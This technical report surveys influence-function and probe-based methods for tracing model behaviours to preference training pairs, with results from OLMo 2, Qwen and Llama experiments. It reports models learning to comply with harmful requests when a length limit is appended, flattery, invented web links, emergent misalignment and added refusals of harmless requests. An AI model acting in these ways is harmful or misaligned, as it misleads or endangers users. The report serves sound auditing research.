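Redundant pairs lower each other's scores. If a group of identical pairs supplies all the curvature along some direction and damping is negligible, increasing the group from one pair to 50 multiplies that curvature by 50 and divides each pair's score by 50. The lower score is correct, because deleting one copy changes little while 49 remain. But it is also harder to distinguish from noise, even though the group as a whole matters as much as before.

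The invented facts that Yu and colleagues taught Qwen3.5-4B belong to their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, released in October 2026, which varies redundancy deliberately. In one of its tasks, the facts are 50 functions, each of which returns one fixed value for every input. Between 1 and 50 documents teach each function, in styles that range from tutorials to unit tests. A query asks for a function's output on a new input. Recall is the share of the function's N documents that appear in a method's top N:

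| Documents per function | Documents to rank | Passes over each document | TRAK, 4,000 numbers | TRAK, 126,976 numbers | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 250 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 500 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

TRAK, which estimates its curvature from densely projected gradients, loses most of its recall at its standard projection size. The projection causes much of this loss, since vectors 32 times longer keep about half of the recall. TRAK's damping is very weak in this test, so the effective dimension could be close to the number of documents. By the earlier rule of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension, each projected gradient would then need at least 25,000 numbers for a set of 2,500 documents.

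The table doesn't isolate the effect of redundancy, because the pool of documents grows from row to row while the number of passes falls. In a separate comparison, Yu and colleagues kept 10 documents per function and doubled the number of functions from 50 to 100. They conclude that the number of facts matters less than redundancy. That holds for most of their methods, but EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22, a larger drop than when the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50.

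Distractors hurt recall even more. For every real document, the researchers added a one-line text with the same wording and answer as the query, but about a different function. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero at every level of redundancy, and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. BM25, an ordinary keyword search, averaged 0.96, helped by the functions' unique names.

The proposed repair has two parts. One is the change described earlier, dropping the factor of 1 − p from each token's gradient, which amounts to using the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], as the loss. The other scores a document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. These are the average recalls with distractors present:

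| Loss | Tokens combined by | Plain inner product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mean of all | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Standard | Sum of all | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Standard | Mean of top 10 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Log-odds | Mean of all | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Log-odds | Sum of all | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Log-odds | Mean of top 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Much of the distractors' effect comes from averaging over tokens, which favours texts of 12 tokens over texts of 240. DPO doesn't average, so a preference audit would avoid that bias. On a harder task, in which the model learned rules for sorting objects, the full repair raised EK-FAC's recall only from 0.19 to 0.55.

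A retraining test on 1.56 million examples is more encouraging for large audits. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model, removed the 11,522 examples that ranked highest for 50 facts, and retrained with eight seeds. Accuracy on those facts fell by 30 percentage points with standard EK-FAC and by 44 with the log-odds loss. Selecting the top tokens made little further difference. Removing all 11,522 examples that annotators had marked as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Finding the documents that state a fact is evidently a different task from finding those that most affect the model's accuracy on it, so the recall figures above may understate how useful the rankings are.

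### Does the repair work for a pairwise loss?

For a preference pair, changing the loss function removes the weight σ(−m) from the gradient, so the score estimates the effect of reversing the label. This change has less effect than it did in the benchmark, because all the tokens in a pair share one weight, and removing it rescales the gradient without changing its direction. In ordinary text, each token has its own factor of 1 − p, so removing these factors changes which tokens dominate the document's gradient.

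With DPO, each token's log-probability gradient inside ∇m also contains a factor of 1 − p. Removing those factors too would mean that the result was no longer the gradient of the margin, and the score would not estimate the effect of either deleting or reversing a pair. A reward model doesn't predict tokens, so it has no such factors.

Keeping only the top tokens is riskier because the scores of the chosen and rejected responses enter with opposite signs, and ∇m depends on their cancellation. If the two responses are identical, the true influence is zero, yet the ten largest token contributions can all be positive, because their negative counterparts in the other response don't make the top ten. Subtracting the two output gradients at every token where the preceding text is the same can prevent the worst of this. This extends the treatment of the shared prompt to any shared opening, but tokens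 can't be matched exactly after the responses diverge. Flattery may also be spread over a whole reply, and the top ten tokens would then miss much of it. The benchmark contains no preference pairs, so the subtraction method would need its own test before an auditor relied on it.

### Why summed scores mispredict group removals

An auditor usually predicts the effect of deleting a group of pairs by adding up their scores. Suppose ten identical pairs each push the parameters with a force of 1 along some direction, and each adds a curvature of 1. The rest of the data and the damping together add another 1, for a total curvature of 11. The summed scores predict a movement of 10/11, or about 0.91. But deleting the pairs also removes their curvature, leaving only 1, so for a quadratic loss the parameters move by 10, which is 11 times the predicted distance.

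A Newton step gets this right by subtracting the deleted pairs' curvature before inverting the matrix. It needs a new inverse for every group, which is impractical when there are many groups to compare. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, take the Newton step for each example separately and add up the results. With Gauss–Newton curvature, a preference pair contributes a matrix of rank one, so the correction is a single number. Each score is multiplied by 1/(1 − h), where

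h = σ(m)σ(−m) ∇mᵀH⁻¹∇m / N

The leverage h is the share of the curvature along a pair's own direction that comes from that pair. The leverages of all the pairs add up to the effective dimension. In the earlier hypothetical dataset of a million pairs, the average leverage is 0.01 with damping of 0.1, and the correction hardly matters. With damping of 0.001, the average is 0.5, and the correction doubles a typical score.

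Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from logistic regressions on images, text and audio. Ordinary influence scores usually underestimated the effect, while rescaled scores stayed close to the effect measured by retraining. Rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged when all the leverages are similar. In a task that separated cats from dogs, the leverages varied, and the ordinary scores did not rank the groups correctly. The rescaled scores also better predicted the effect of removing a single mislabelled image, which is close to what an auditor wants.

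Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of near-duplicates. In the example with ten identical pairs, h is 1/11 and the corrected prediction is 1.0, still a tenth of the true movement. Each correction accounts for removing one pair and assumes that the other nine stay.

Without such clusters, a larger dataset can make summed influence more accurate. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse logistic regression with N examples and d normally distributed features. When s examples are removed at random, their result implies a relative gap of about (s + d)/N between summed influence and a Newton step, ignoring constants and logarithms. With an effective dimension of 10,800 for d, deleting 10,000 random pairs from a million would give a gap of around 2%. The proof assumes that s and d are both much smaller than √N, although Rubinstein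 and Hopkins expect similar behaviour beyond that range. Pairs that an auditor picks for a shared flaw are not a random sample and are likely to overlap.

There is a separate error in treating the query f as linear. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second-order term with one contribution for every two members of a group. For preference pairs a and b, it is proportional to

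σ(−m_a) σ(−m_b) ∇m_aᵀ H⁻¹H_f H⁻¹ ∇m_b

where H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f. If f is a loss, this is generally positive for two pairs that reward the same thing, so adding both to a dataset helps less than their separate scores suggest. It is negative if they reward opposite things.

On groups of similar examples in six small experiments, the extra term raised the correlation with retraining by up to 0.67. Heo and colleagues then used three methods to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged the results over seven tasks. Random selection scored 63.0, and choosing the examples with the highest summed influence scored 57.3. The interaction-aware version, which penalises overlap with examples already chosen, scored 66.9. On one set of school mathematics problems, summed influence scored 19% and random selection scored 47%. The two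 influence methods differed only in the interaction term, so redundancy probably explains why the highest-scoring examples worked so badly together.

An audit can use this term to keep copies off its reading list. With each pair stored as a vector of 8,192 numbers, a GPU would take around a minute to choose 10,000 pairs one at a time from a million, once the vectors are in its memory. The pairwise loss on a set of test pairs would work as the query, but a plain difference between two reward scores would not. Heo and colleagues approximate H_f by a Gauss–Newton matrix, which is zero for such a difference because the difference is linear in the model's outputs.

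### Scoring groups instead of single pairs

Auditors can reduce the noise by averaging scores over groups that share a data source, a generating model or a topic. With 100 groups of 10,000 pairs each and independent projection errors, the standard deviation of a group's average error is 0.00011. The largest of the 100 errors is about 0.0003, compared with 0.054 for single pairs. Averaging helps less when the errors are correlated. If the gradients within a group have an average cosine of 0.01, the standard deviation is ten times higher, at 0.0011.

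Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, used averaging to study the pretraining data of OLMo3-7B. They considered scores for individual documents too noisy to interpret, citing earlier work on the fragility of influence estimates, but didn't measure the noise themselves. They sorted web documents into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and sampled up to 10,000 from each, or 5.7 million in all. They then used TrackStar to score every sampled document against four benchmarks and averaged the scores within each bin. The pattern of averages across bins for SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, was quite unlike the patterns for the other three benchmarks, which covered science and academic knowledge.

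To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues trained the model to forget the highest-scoring documents in a topic, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from forgetting random documents in the same topic. Their project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the median extra loss as 1.60 percentage points for SocialIQA, 0.20 and 0.17 for two knowledge tests, and −0.26 for a science test. Only the SocialIQA result is strong. Because both sets of documents came from the same topic, the experiment mainly tests whether document scores work within a topic. It provides little evidence on whether a high-scoring bin matters more than a low-scoring one, which is the claim that averaging is meant to support.

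Averaging also does not remove a bias that a whole group shares. A method that favours short texts will score every group of short texts too high. Matlin and colleagues sampled the bins equally, although the largest contains over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so their averages describe the influence of a typical document in a bin, not the bin's total contribution. An auditor deciding which source to remove should multiply each source's average by its number of pairs.

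A large group's average can hide a small share of high-scoring pairs. If 1% of the pairs from one source have a cosine of 0.2 with the query and the rest have a cosine of 0, the group's average is 0.002. That average stands out clearly if the errors are independent, but not if correlated errors give it a standard deviation of 0.0011. Comparing the highest scores within each group, as well as the averages, would make such a minority easier to find.

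Groups are few enough to test directly. A developer can retrain without each of 20 sources, and Goodfire's work on OLMo 2, covered in the next section, removed pairs according to which model generated them. Direct tests also avoid the errors from adding up estimates for individual pairs, which are likely to be worst for a large group of similar pairs. After finding a suspicious group of 10,000, the auditor can rank the pairs inside it. The auditor then has to distinguish a pair with a true cosine of 0.04 from one or two false matches, compared with 150 in the full dataset.

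## Results on real preference datasets

The main published tests of influence scores on preference data have used between 5,000 and 378,000 pairs. On reward models, researchers have mostly used the scores to find wrong labels. On a DPO model, they have also traced a harmful behaviour back to the pairs that caused it, and compared gradient-based methods with activation probes and judge models, which don't need gradients.

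### Planted errors in a reward model

Min and colleagues planted errors in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which people compared replies from an AI assistant. They ran two experiments, each with 15,000 pairs about helpfulness. To imitate labellers who favour length, they marked the longer response as chosen in a fifth of the pairs, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. To imitate labellers who like flattery, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate responses for sycophancy from 1 to 5. They then reversed 4.17% of the labels in favour of the more sycophantic response, but only where the ratings differed by less than 1.5, so these errors were subtle.

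They then trained their Llama-3-8B reward model for four epochs and used DataInf on compressed gradients to score each training pair by its effect on the loss over clean pairs that went against the bias. These were 2,629 pairs with a shorter chosen response for length, and 171 pairs with a less sycophantic chosen response for sycophancy. A training pair with a high score raises this loss, so it is more likely to be reversed.

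The results are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a random reversed pair scores higher than a random unreversed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels | 984 | 626 |
| AUC, compressed gradients | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUC, uncompressed DataInf | 0.794 | 0.715 |

If the scores of reversed and unreversed pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, the 500 highest-scoring pairs would include about 200 of the length errors and 84 of the sycophancy errors, compared with 33 and 21 among 500 random pairs. An auditor would read about six of these pairs to find one planted sycophancy error. The true performance is probably a little better, because Anthropic-HH already contained wrong labels, which the test counts as correct.

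A much simpler rule, flagging every pair whose chosen response is longer, would catch all the reversed pairs. It would also flag about 72% of the unreversed pairs, judging by how many labels Min and colleagues had to reverse, so its AUC would be about 0.64. The influence scores evidently detect something besides length.

Min and colleagues also tried four statistical detectors, which reached AUCs of about 0.6. Two measured how far a training pair's activations lay from those of the clean pairs. A third used the reward model's confidence in the label, and the fourth used its uncertainty between the two responses. Ranking pairs by confidence is the same as ranking them by loss, so sorting by loss worked poorly here. This may be because four epochs were enough for the model to memorise many of the wrong labels.

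GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse than the influence scores when asked directly which response was more helpful. At the same false alarm rate, the influence scores' detection rate for sycophancy errors was 14.8% higher than GPT-4o's and 11.9% higher than Gemini's. For length errors, it was 5.3% and 25.6% higher, respectively. Both models date from 2024, and a current one might well do better.

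For 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. Uncompressed DataInf took 28.8 hours. Storing its gradients would need up to 16 TB, so the program computes each one at least twice instead. Compression does not seem to have reduced accuracy, since the AUCs differ by no more than 0.006, but this comparison used only datasets of 15,000 pairs.

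The choice of query mattered more. Fifty clean pairs were enough for accurate detection, but they had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues drew the clean pairs from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. An auditor who writes test prompts from scratch could lose as much accuracy from this mismatch as from any of the approximations in earlier sections.

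### Wrong labels in the original data

Planted errors follow a single rule, and real labelling mistakes are messier. Min and colleagues therefore scored the original Anthropic-HH data with the length query and had people check the labels of the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores, along with 100 random pairs:

| | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
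| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Someone has to read the pairs, because automatically reversing all 100 top-ranked labels would have corrected 47 and introduced 38 errors.

In the planted experiments, reversing the labels of a few harmful pairs and retraining made the reward model more accurate on the concise and less sycophantic pairs. The query gradients came from those same sets, so this confirms that the scores predict how relabeling affects the sets used to compute them, but it is weaker evidence that the reward model improved in general.

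Min and colleagues also tested whether influence scores could help a labeller learn to agree with an expert. HelpSteer2 includes human ratings of each response's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A simulated expert preferred the response with the higher weighted sum of these ratings. A simulated non-expert used different weights, for example rewarding verbosity where the expert penalised it. The non-expert labelled 8,218 pairs and the expert 432. At first, the two agreed on about 73% of labels.

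The researchers trained a reward model on the non-expert's labels and computed each pair's influence on the loss for the expert's pairs. They then used a linear classifier to find which ratings separated the helpful pairs from the harmful ones, and adjusted the non-expert's weights accordingly. Agreement rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. Real labellers would be harder to correct, since they may disagree about how correct a response is as well as how much it matters that it is correct.

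### Removing harmful pairs to improve accuracy

Finding wrong labels is useful only if correcting or removing them changes the model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested this on TL;DR, a dataset of people's choices between two summaries of the same text. To save computation, they kept only about 8,500 pairs with short summaries and discarded the original texts, so their 1-billion-parameter reward model scored summaries without the texts they summarised.

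Retraining without the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence scores gave 1.5% higher accuracy than training on all the data, but the difference was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as removing none. Plain gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, was about as good as random removal at finding harmful pairs. However, gradient similarity and influence scores largely agreed on which pairs were the worst, so the gap between these two methods may also be noise.

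The results for helpful pairs were much clearer. Removing the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful lowered the model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence functions left it at around 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that the model learns something new from helpful pairs, in directions where the loss is still fairly flat and the inverse Hessian makes little difference. They suggest that harmful pairs contradict the rest of the data, in directions where many other pairs have already created curvature.

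If that is right, an audit would need the Hessian to find a few mislabelled pairs that contradict thousands of correct ones, but might not need it to find a bias that most labellers share, because few pairs oppose that bias.

Zhang and colleagues found that the pairs with the highest influence scores aren't necessarily the best training data. They trained two small models with DPO on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, another public dataset, and used plain gradient inner products to estimate how much each pair helped on 3,000 validation pairs. They then split the training pairs into thirds by score and continued training on each third separately.

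On 300 test pairs, the lowest third made the models worse, with rising loss and an average margin below zero. The middle third steadily improved both measures. With the highest third, the loss fell and then rose, although the average margin kept growing. This can happen when a few margins become very large while many others shrink. For example, two pairs with margins of 1 have an average loss of 0.31. If the margins change to 10 and −2, their average rises to 4, but the average loss rises to 1.06.

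Zhang and colleagues propose a truncated influence function, which keeps only pairs that score between two thresholds. They think preferences are too subjective for any validation set to represent fully, so the highest-scoring pairs overfit to it. Redundancy could produce the same pattern, and may have done so when Heo and colleagues chose instruction examples by summed influence. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and its scores also leave out curvature. Either way, an auditor should read both the highest- and lowest-scoring pairs, because a pair that is poor training data overall can still have a large effect on one behaviour.

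Computing these scores, including the validation gradients, took almost ten hours for the 1-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed two substitutes that need only forward passes. One is the pair's margin, and the other compares the pair's loss under the current model with its loss under a copy trained on the validation pairs. Scoring all 5,000 pairs this way takes five minutes, not counting the time to train the copy.

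On one of the models, the loss difference correlated with the gradient scores at 0.77. The pairs selected using both substitutes overlapped by 70% to 78% with those selected using the gradient scores. If each selection contained half of the data or more, as in the paper's main experiments, random selections would overlap by at least 50%. Even so, training on the selected 50% to 64% of the data improved average win rates by 13.58% over training on all of it. Zhang and colleagues also found that a pair that helps one model can harm another, which is another reason to score pairs with the model being audited.

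### Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a behaviour that nobody had planted in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model with public checkpoints from before and after DPO. Both checkpoints refuse to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. If the user adds "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier checkpoint still refuses, but the DPO checkpoint complies 95% of the time. Xiao and Aranguri call such an addition a distractor. They found 120 requests of this kind in a collection of real conversations, sampled 100 responses to each, and had GPT-5-mini judge how many were harmful. The rate of harmful responses rose sharply after DPO, and even more in the 32-billion-parameter version.

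The DPO dataset has 378,000 pairs. For each prompt, its creators collected answers from several of 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and used the highest-graded answer as the chosen response. GPT-4o may have graded compliant answers above refusals because the compliant answers followed the formatting instructions, which would explain how the behaviour got into the data.

Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,000 pairs in three ways:

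| Method | How it scores a pair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Compares the model's internal activations on the two responses with a "harmful compliance" direction | 12 H100-hours, about $30 |
| LESS, adapted to DPO | Compares the pair's gradient with those of 150 example pairs | 128 H100-hours, about $320 |
| Judge model | GPT-5-mini rates both responses for toxicity, and the score is the difference | $500 in API fees |

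To build the probe, they collected 150 prompts with distractors for which the DPO model complied and the earlier model refused. They ran both responses to each prompt through the earlier model, averaged its layer 20 activations over tokens, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful response's average. The probe is the mean of these 150 differences. A training pair's score is the cosine similarity between the probe and the same kind of difference between the pair's chosen and rejected responses.

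They also checked that the direction had a causal effect. Adding it to the earlier model's activations made the model start complying with harmful requests, but only when there was a distractor.

LESS used its original settings and 150 preference pairs made from the same prompts, with the harmful response as the chosen one.

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, and repeating the DPO training reduced the harmful response rate by 63%. LESS and the judge produced smaller reductions when the same number of pairs was removed, but both did better than the probe at the smallest removal size. This suggests that the probe's advantage lay further down the ranking, which matters for an audit in which people read the top few thousand pairs.

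LESS is also a fairly weak representative of gradient methods because it uses no Hessian and only a proxy adapter. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how EK-FAC or a method that follows the whole training run would have done.

The $30 covers only the scoring. To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests, then sampled 100 responses from each checkpoint, with and without distractors, and had GPT-5-mini score them all. That is 3.2 million responses, compared with the 756,000 in the training data that the judge had to score. At the same price per response, the search would have cost about $2,100, though a smaller search might have been enough. LESS used the same prompts, so the probe still costs about a tenth as much, excluding the search for both. The probe compares less favourably with the judge, which needed only a short written instruction.

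The pairs that the probe ranked highest often looked mislabelled: the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Reversing the labels of these pairs instead of deleting them reduced the behaviour by 78%, but slightly lowered scores on a mathematics test. Both reversing and deleting made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Xiao and Aranguri also looked for the language models responsible for the behaviour. For each of the 20 models, they calculated the share of its chosen responses that came from the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair involving any of the four models with the highest shares. The most effective version of this reduced the behaviour by 84%, but it deletes far more data. If the 20 models contributed equally, about 37% of pairs, or around 140,000, would involve at least one of those four. The four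 models with the highest shares also varied with the ranking method. The most effective set came from a version of the probe that compared each pair with all 150 differences separately and kept the best match, instead of averaging the differences first.

### How influence functions become activation probes

A probe can work as an attribution method even though it uses no training gradients and no Hessian. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives this kind of probe from an influence function by a series of simplifications.

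The method starts with a new query. Let a(x) be the activations at one layer for input x, and let v be a direction in that layer that represents a concept, such as sycophancy. For a test input x, the query is f = v·a(x), which measures how strongly the concept is active without depending on any particular wording. A concept influence score is an ordinary influence score for this query, including the inverse Hessian.

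To simplify it, write J for the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the query gradient is J_testᵀv. The training gradient, for the parameters up to that layer, is J_trainᵀ(∂ℓ/∂a), where ∂ℓ/∂a is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The remaining steps are:

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score becomes −vᵀM(∂ℓ/∂a), where M = J_test J_trainᵀ.
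2. Replace M with the identity matrix too, which leaves −v·(∂ℓ/∂a).
3. Replace −∂ℓ/∂a with a(y) − a(y′), the difference between the activations for the training response y and for the response y′ that the model would have written itself. This gives a method called projection difference.
4. Leave out a(y′), so that the score is just v·a(y). Kowal and colleagues call this a vector filter.

A preference pair already contains a second response, so the natural counterpart of projection difference is

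v·[a(y⁺) − a(y⁻)]

which is Xiao and Aranguri's score before they scale it to a cosine. The difference in activations takes the place of ∇m, and the weight σ(−m) has disappeared. The probe is therefore closer to estimating the effect of reversing a label than of deleting a pair, which fits the larger reduction that they got from reversing labels.

Kowal and colleagues describe the simplified methods as first-order approximations, which is fair for dropping the Hessian, but the later steps have no error bound. The most drastic of these steps is replacing M with the identity matrix. M describes how a parameter change that moves activations on a training example also moves them on a test prompt. Without M, the score can show that a training example raises a concept only if that concept appears in the example itself. For example, training on flawed mathematics might make a model malicious even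 though the mathematics contains no malice, and the score would miss this.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, removed those at the top and retrained. Concept influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The simplified methods were competitive on opinions and medical advice, where the harm is visible in the text. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples.

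| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 s | 20.4× |
| Projection difference | 142 s | 8.2× |
| Influence function | 1,161 s | – |
| Concept influence | 1,170 s | 1.0× |

The times for the two gradient methods don't include fitting the inverse Hessian, so the speed-up for a single audit would be larger. Projection difference takes longer than the vector filter because the model has to write its own response to every training prompt. Preference datasets supply both responses, so the model can skip this step. Xiao and Aranguri's speed-up over LESS was about 11-fold.

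Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on real supervised data, the English part of OpenAssistant's collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but an "evil" score of 0.8. The fastest method did best overall, but there was so little harmful behaviour to begin with that the test is a weak comparison of the methods.

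FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence* recommends gradients when the training data and the behaviour come from very different domains, and probes when they are close. The OLMo 2 result fits this advice, because the responsible pairs contained harmful requests with formatting instructions, just like the prompts that triggered the behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know where a behaviour came from doesn't know which case applies. If a probe finds nothing, there may be no responsible pairs, or they may look unrelated to the behaviour.

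### Reading a preference dataset before training

Activations can also be used to audit a dataset without choosing a behaviour in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers used statistical tests to find which features differed between the chosen and rejected responses, and treated each difference as a prediction of what DPO would teach.

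The main dataset was Dolci, whose roughly 260,000 preference pairs were used to train the OLMo 3 models. Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, publishes the individual pairs and the intermediate checkpoints, which outsiders need for this kind of work. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of the research, reports that the predictions matched what models learned with an R² of 0.9. This figure measures how well the method predicts the behaviours models learn from the whole dataset, not whether it attributes each behaviour to the right pairs.

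DPO on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, as DPO on OLMo 2's data had. The researchers traced this largely to pairs that presented such requests as fiction, with a compliant response marked as chosen. They could prevent the loss of safety while keeping most of the gain in general performance.

They also found that models learned to give more web links in answers on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented. Flattery hardly changed overall, but it increased in answers to nonsensical physics questions meant to sound profound. Another cluster rewarded vivid fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish. An auditor working from a list of queries probably wouldn't think of these last two.

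The interventions only partly removed the invented links and the flattery about physics. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with traits that they planted themselves by rewriting the data for 5% of prompts. The traits ranged from mentioning goblins to avoiding conflict, and the goblins appeared in about half of the trained model's responses. The researchers tried four remedies:

- removing the tokens that express the trait
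- adding a prompt during training that asks for the trait, so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit
- adding the trait's direction to the activations during training, for the same reason
- subtracting a score for the trait from the reward

All four methods worked to some extent, but removing tokens was less reliable for traits spread across a whole response. The reward penalty and the changes to prompts and activations don't require finding a limited set of responsible pairs, which is an advantage if no such set exists.

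### Behaviours that survive filtering

Rosser and Lee, in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, report that removing the highest-ranked examples often makes no difference. They worked with supervised data for OLMo 3 7B. Starting from a checkpoint before fine-tuning, they trained a rank-64 adapter on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the full dataset. They chose seven behaviours that appeared to increase with this training:

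- bold formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- mentioning ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with EK-FAC, a probe, an activation-based method similar to Xiao and Aranguri's, and a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the results with random removal. For most behaviours, no method was consistently better than random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use that combination any less. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

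Refusal was the exception. Rosser and Lee used probes and judges to find the examples that taught it, and removing these examples lowered the refusal rate. They then trained a separate adapter on coding problems alone, which didn't teach refusal. When they added the examples that the probe or the judge had ranked in the top 25%, refusal returned.

They also checked their methods on a problem with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless conversations, and had each method remove half of the total:

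| Method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation-based | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The methods clearly can find harmful data when it comes from a distinct source. But EK-FAC did surprisingly badly. It removed more of the financial examples than the activation-based method, but left twice as much misalignment. With 800 answers per model, its advantage over random removal is within sampling error. This result conflicts with Kowal and colleagues' experiments, in which ordinary influence functions reliably reduced misalignment. Both teams used EK-FAC on models of about 7 billion parameters, and their results don't show why they differ.

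EK-FAC took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs for the 25,000 examples. Most of that time was spent fitting the curvature, which Rosser and Lee could reuse for all seven behaviours. Retraining took more time and money than any of the attribution methods.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why filtering failed. The model may learn the behaviours from so many examples that no small subset matters. Or the behaviours may already exist in the starting checkpoint as part of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning brings out. They lean towards the persona explanation, because training only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems also produced most of the behaviours. OLMo 3's earlier training had included instructions and reasoning traces, and filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint trained without them.

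In another test, they cut off the fully fine-tuned model's responses just before a behaviour appeared and had the starting checkpoint continue them. The checkpoint usually showed the same behaviour, except for refusal and validating feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught. But filtering didn't reliably remove the validation of feelings, so the persona explanation must be incomplete.

The experiment was small, and only 49% of the adapter-trained model's responses passed as usable answers from an assistant, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. Some of the apparent changes in behaviour may therefore reflect how well each retrained model had learned to act as an assistant. For example, one probe seemed to remove ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the starting checkpoint on everything else.

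The judge's instructions may also have been unsuitable. For validating feelings, Rosser and Lee told it to ignore the topic of each example and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. That could have made it overlook the examples that contained the phrase itself.

DPO might be easier to audit than this supervised training because it starts from a model that already acts as an assistant. Changes during DPO are less likely to come from the assistant persona emerging, and the difference between two responses isolates what the pair rewards. But the clearest success on DPO, in OLMo 2, concerned compliance with harmful requests, which is the opposite of refusal, the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter out. The evidence from preference pairs is weaker for flattery. It consists of an AUC of 0.711 on planted errors in a reward model and an increase in flattery about physics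 that Bhalla and colleagues could detect but not fully remove.

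## The cost of auditing a production-scale dataset

UltraFeedback has 61,135 preference pairs, Dolci has 259,922, and the DPO dataset for OLMo 2 has about 378,000. Production datasets can be much larger. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 lists about 2.9 million comparisons, roughly half of which Meta collected itself. Newer figures are scarce. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) notes that most developers of frontier models don't disclose their preference pairs, often because of licences or intellectual property.

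Suppose a developer wants to audit 3 million pairs for 20 behaviours. A current dataset might be larger or smaller, but the compute required grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, so the estimates are easy to adjust.

### Scoring the pairs

Three groups have published timings for gradient-based scoring on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Measurement | Method | GPU-seconds per pair | GPU-hours for 3 million pairs |
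|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, OLMo 2 7B | LESS, several checkpoints | 1.22 | 1,020 |
| Min and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | DataInf, one checkpoint | 0.40 | 330 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Projected EK-FAC, one checkpoint | 0.095 | 80 |

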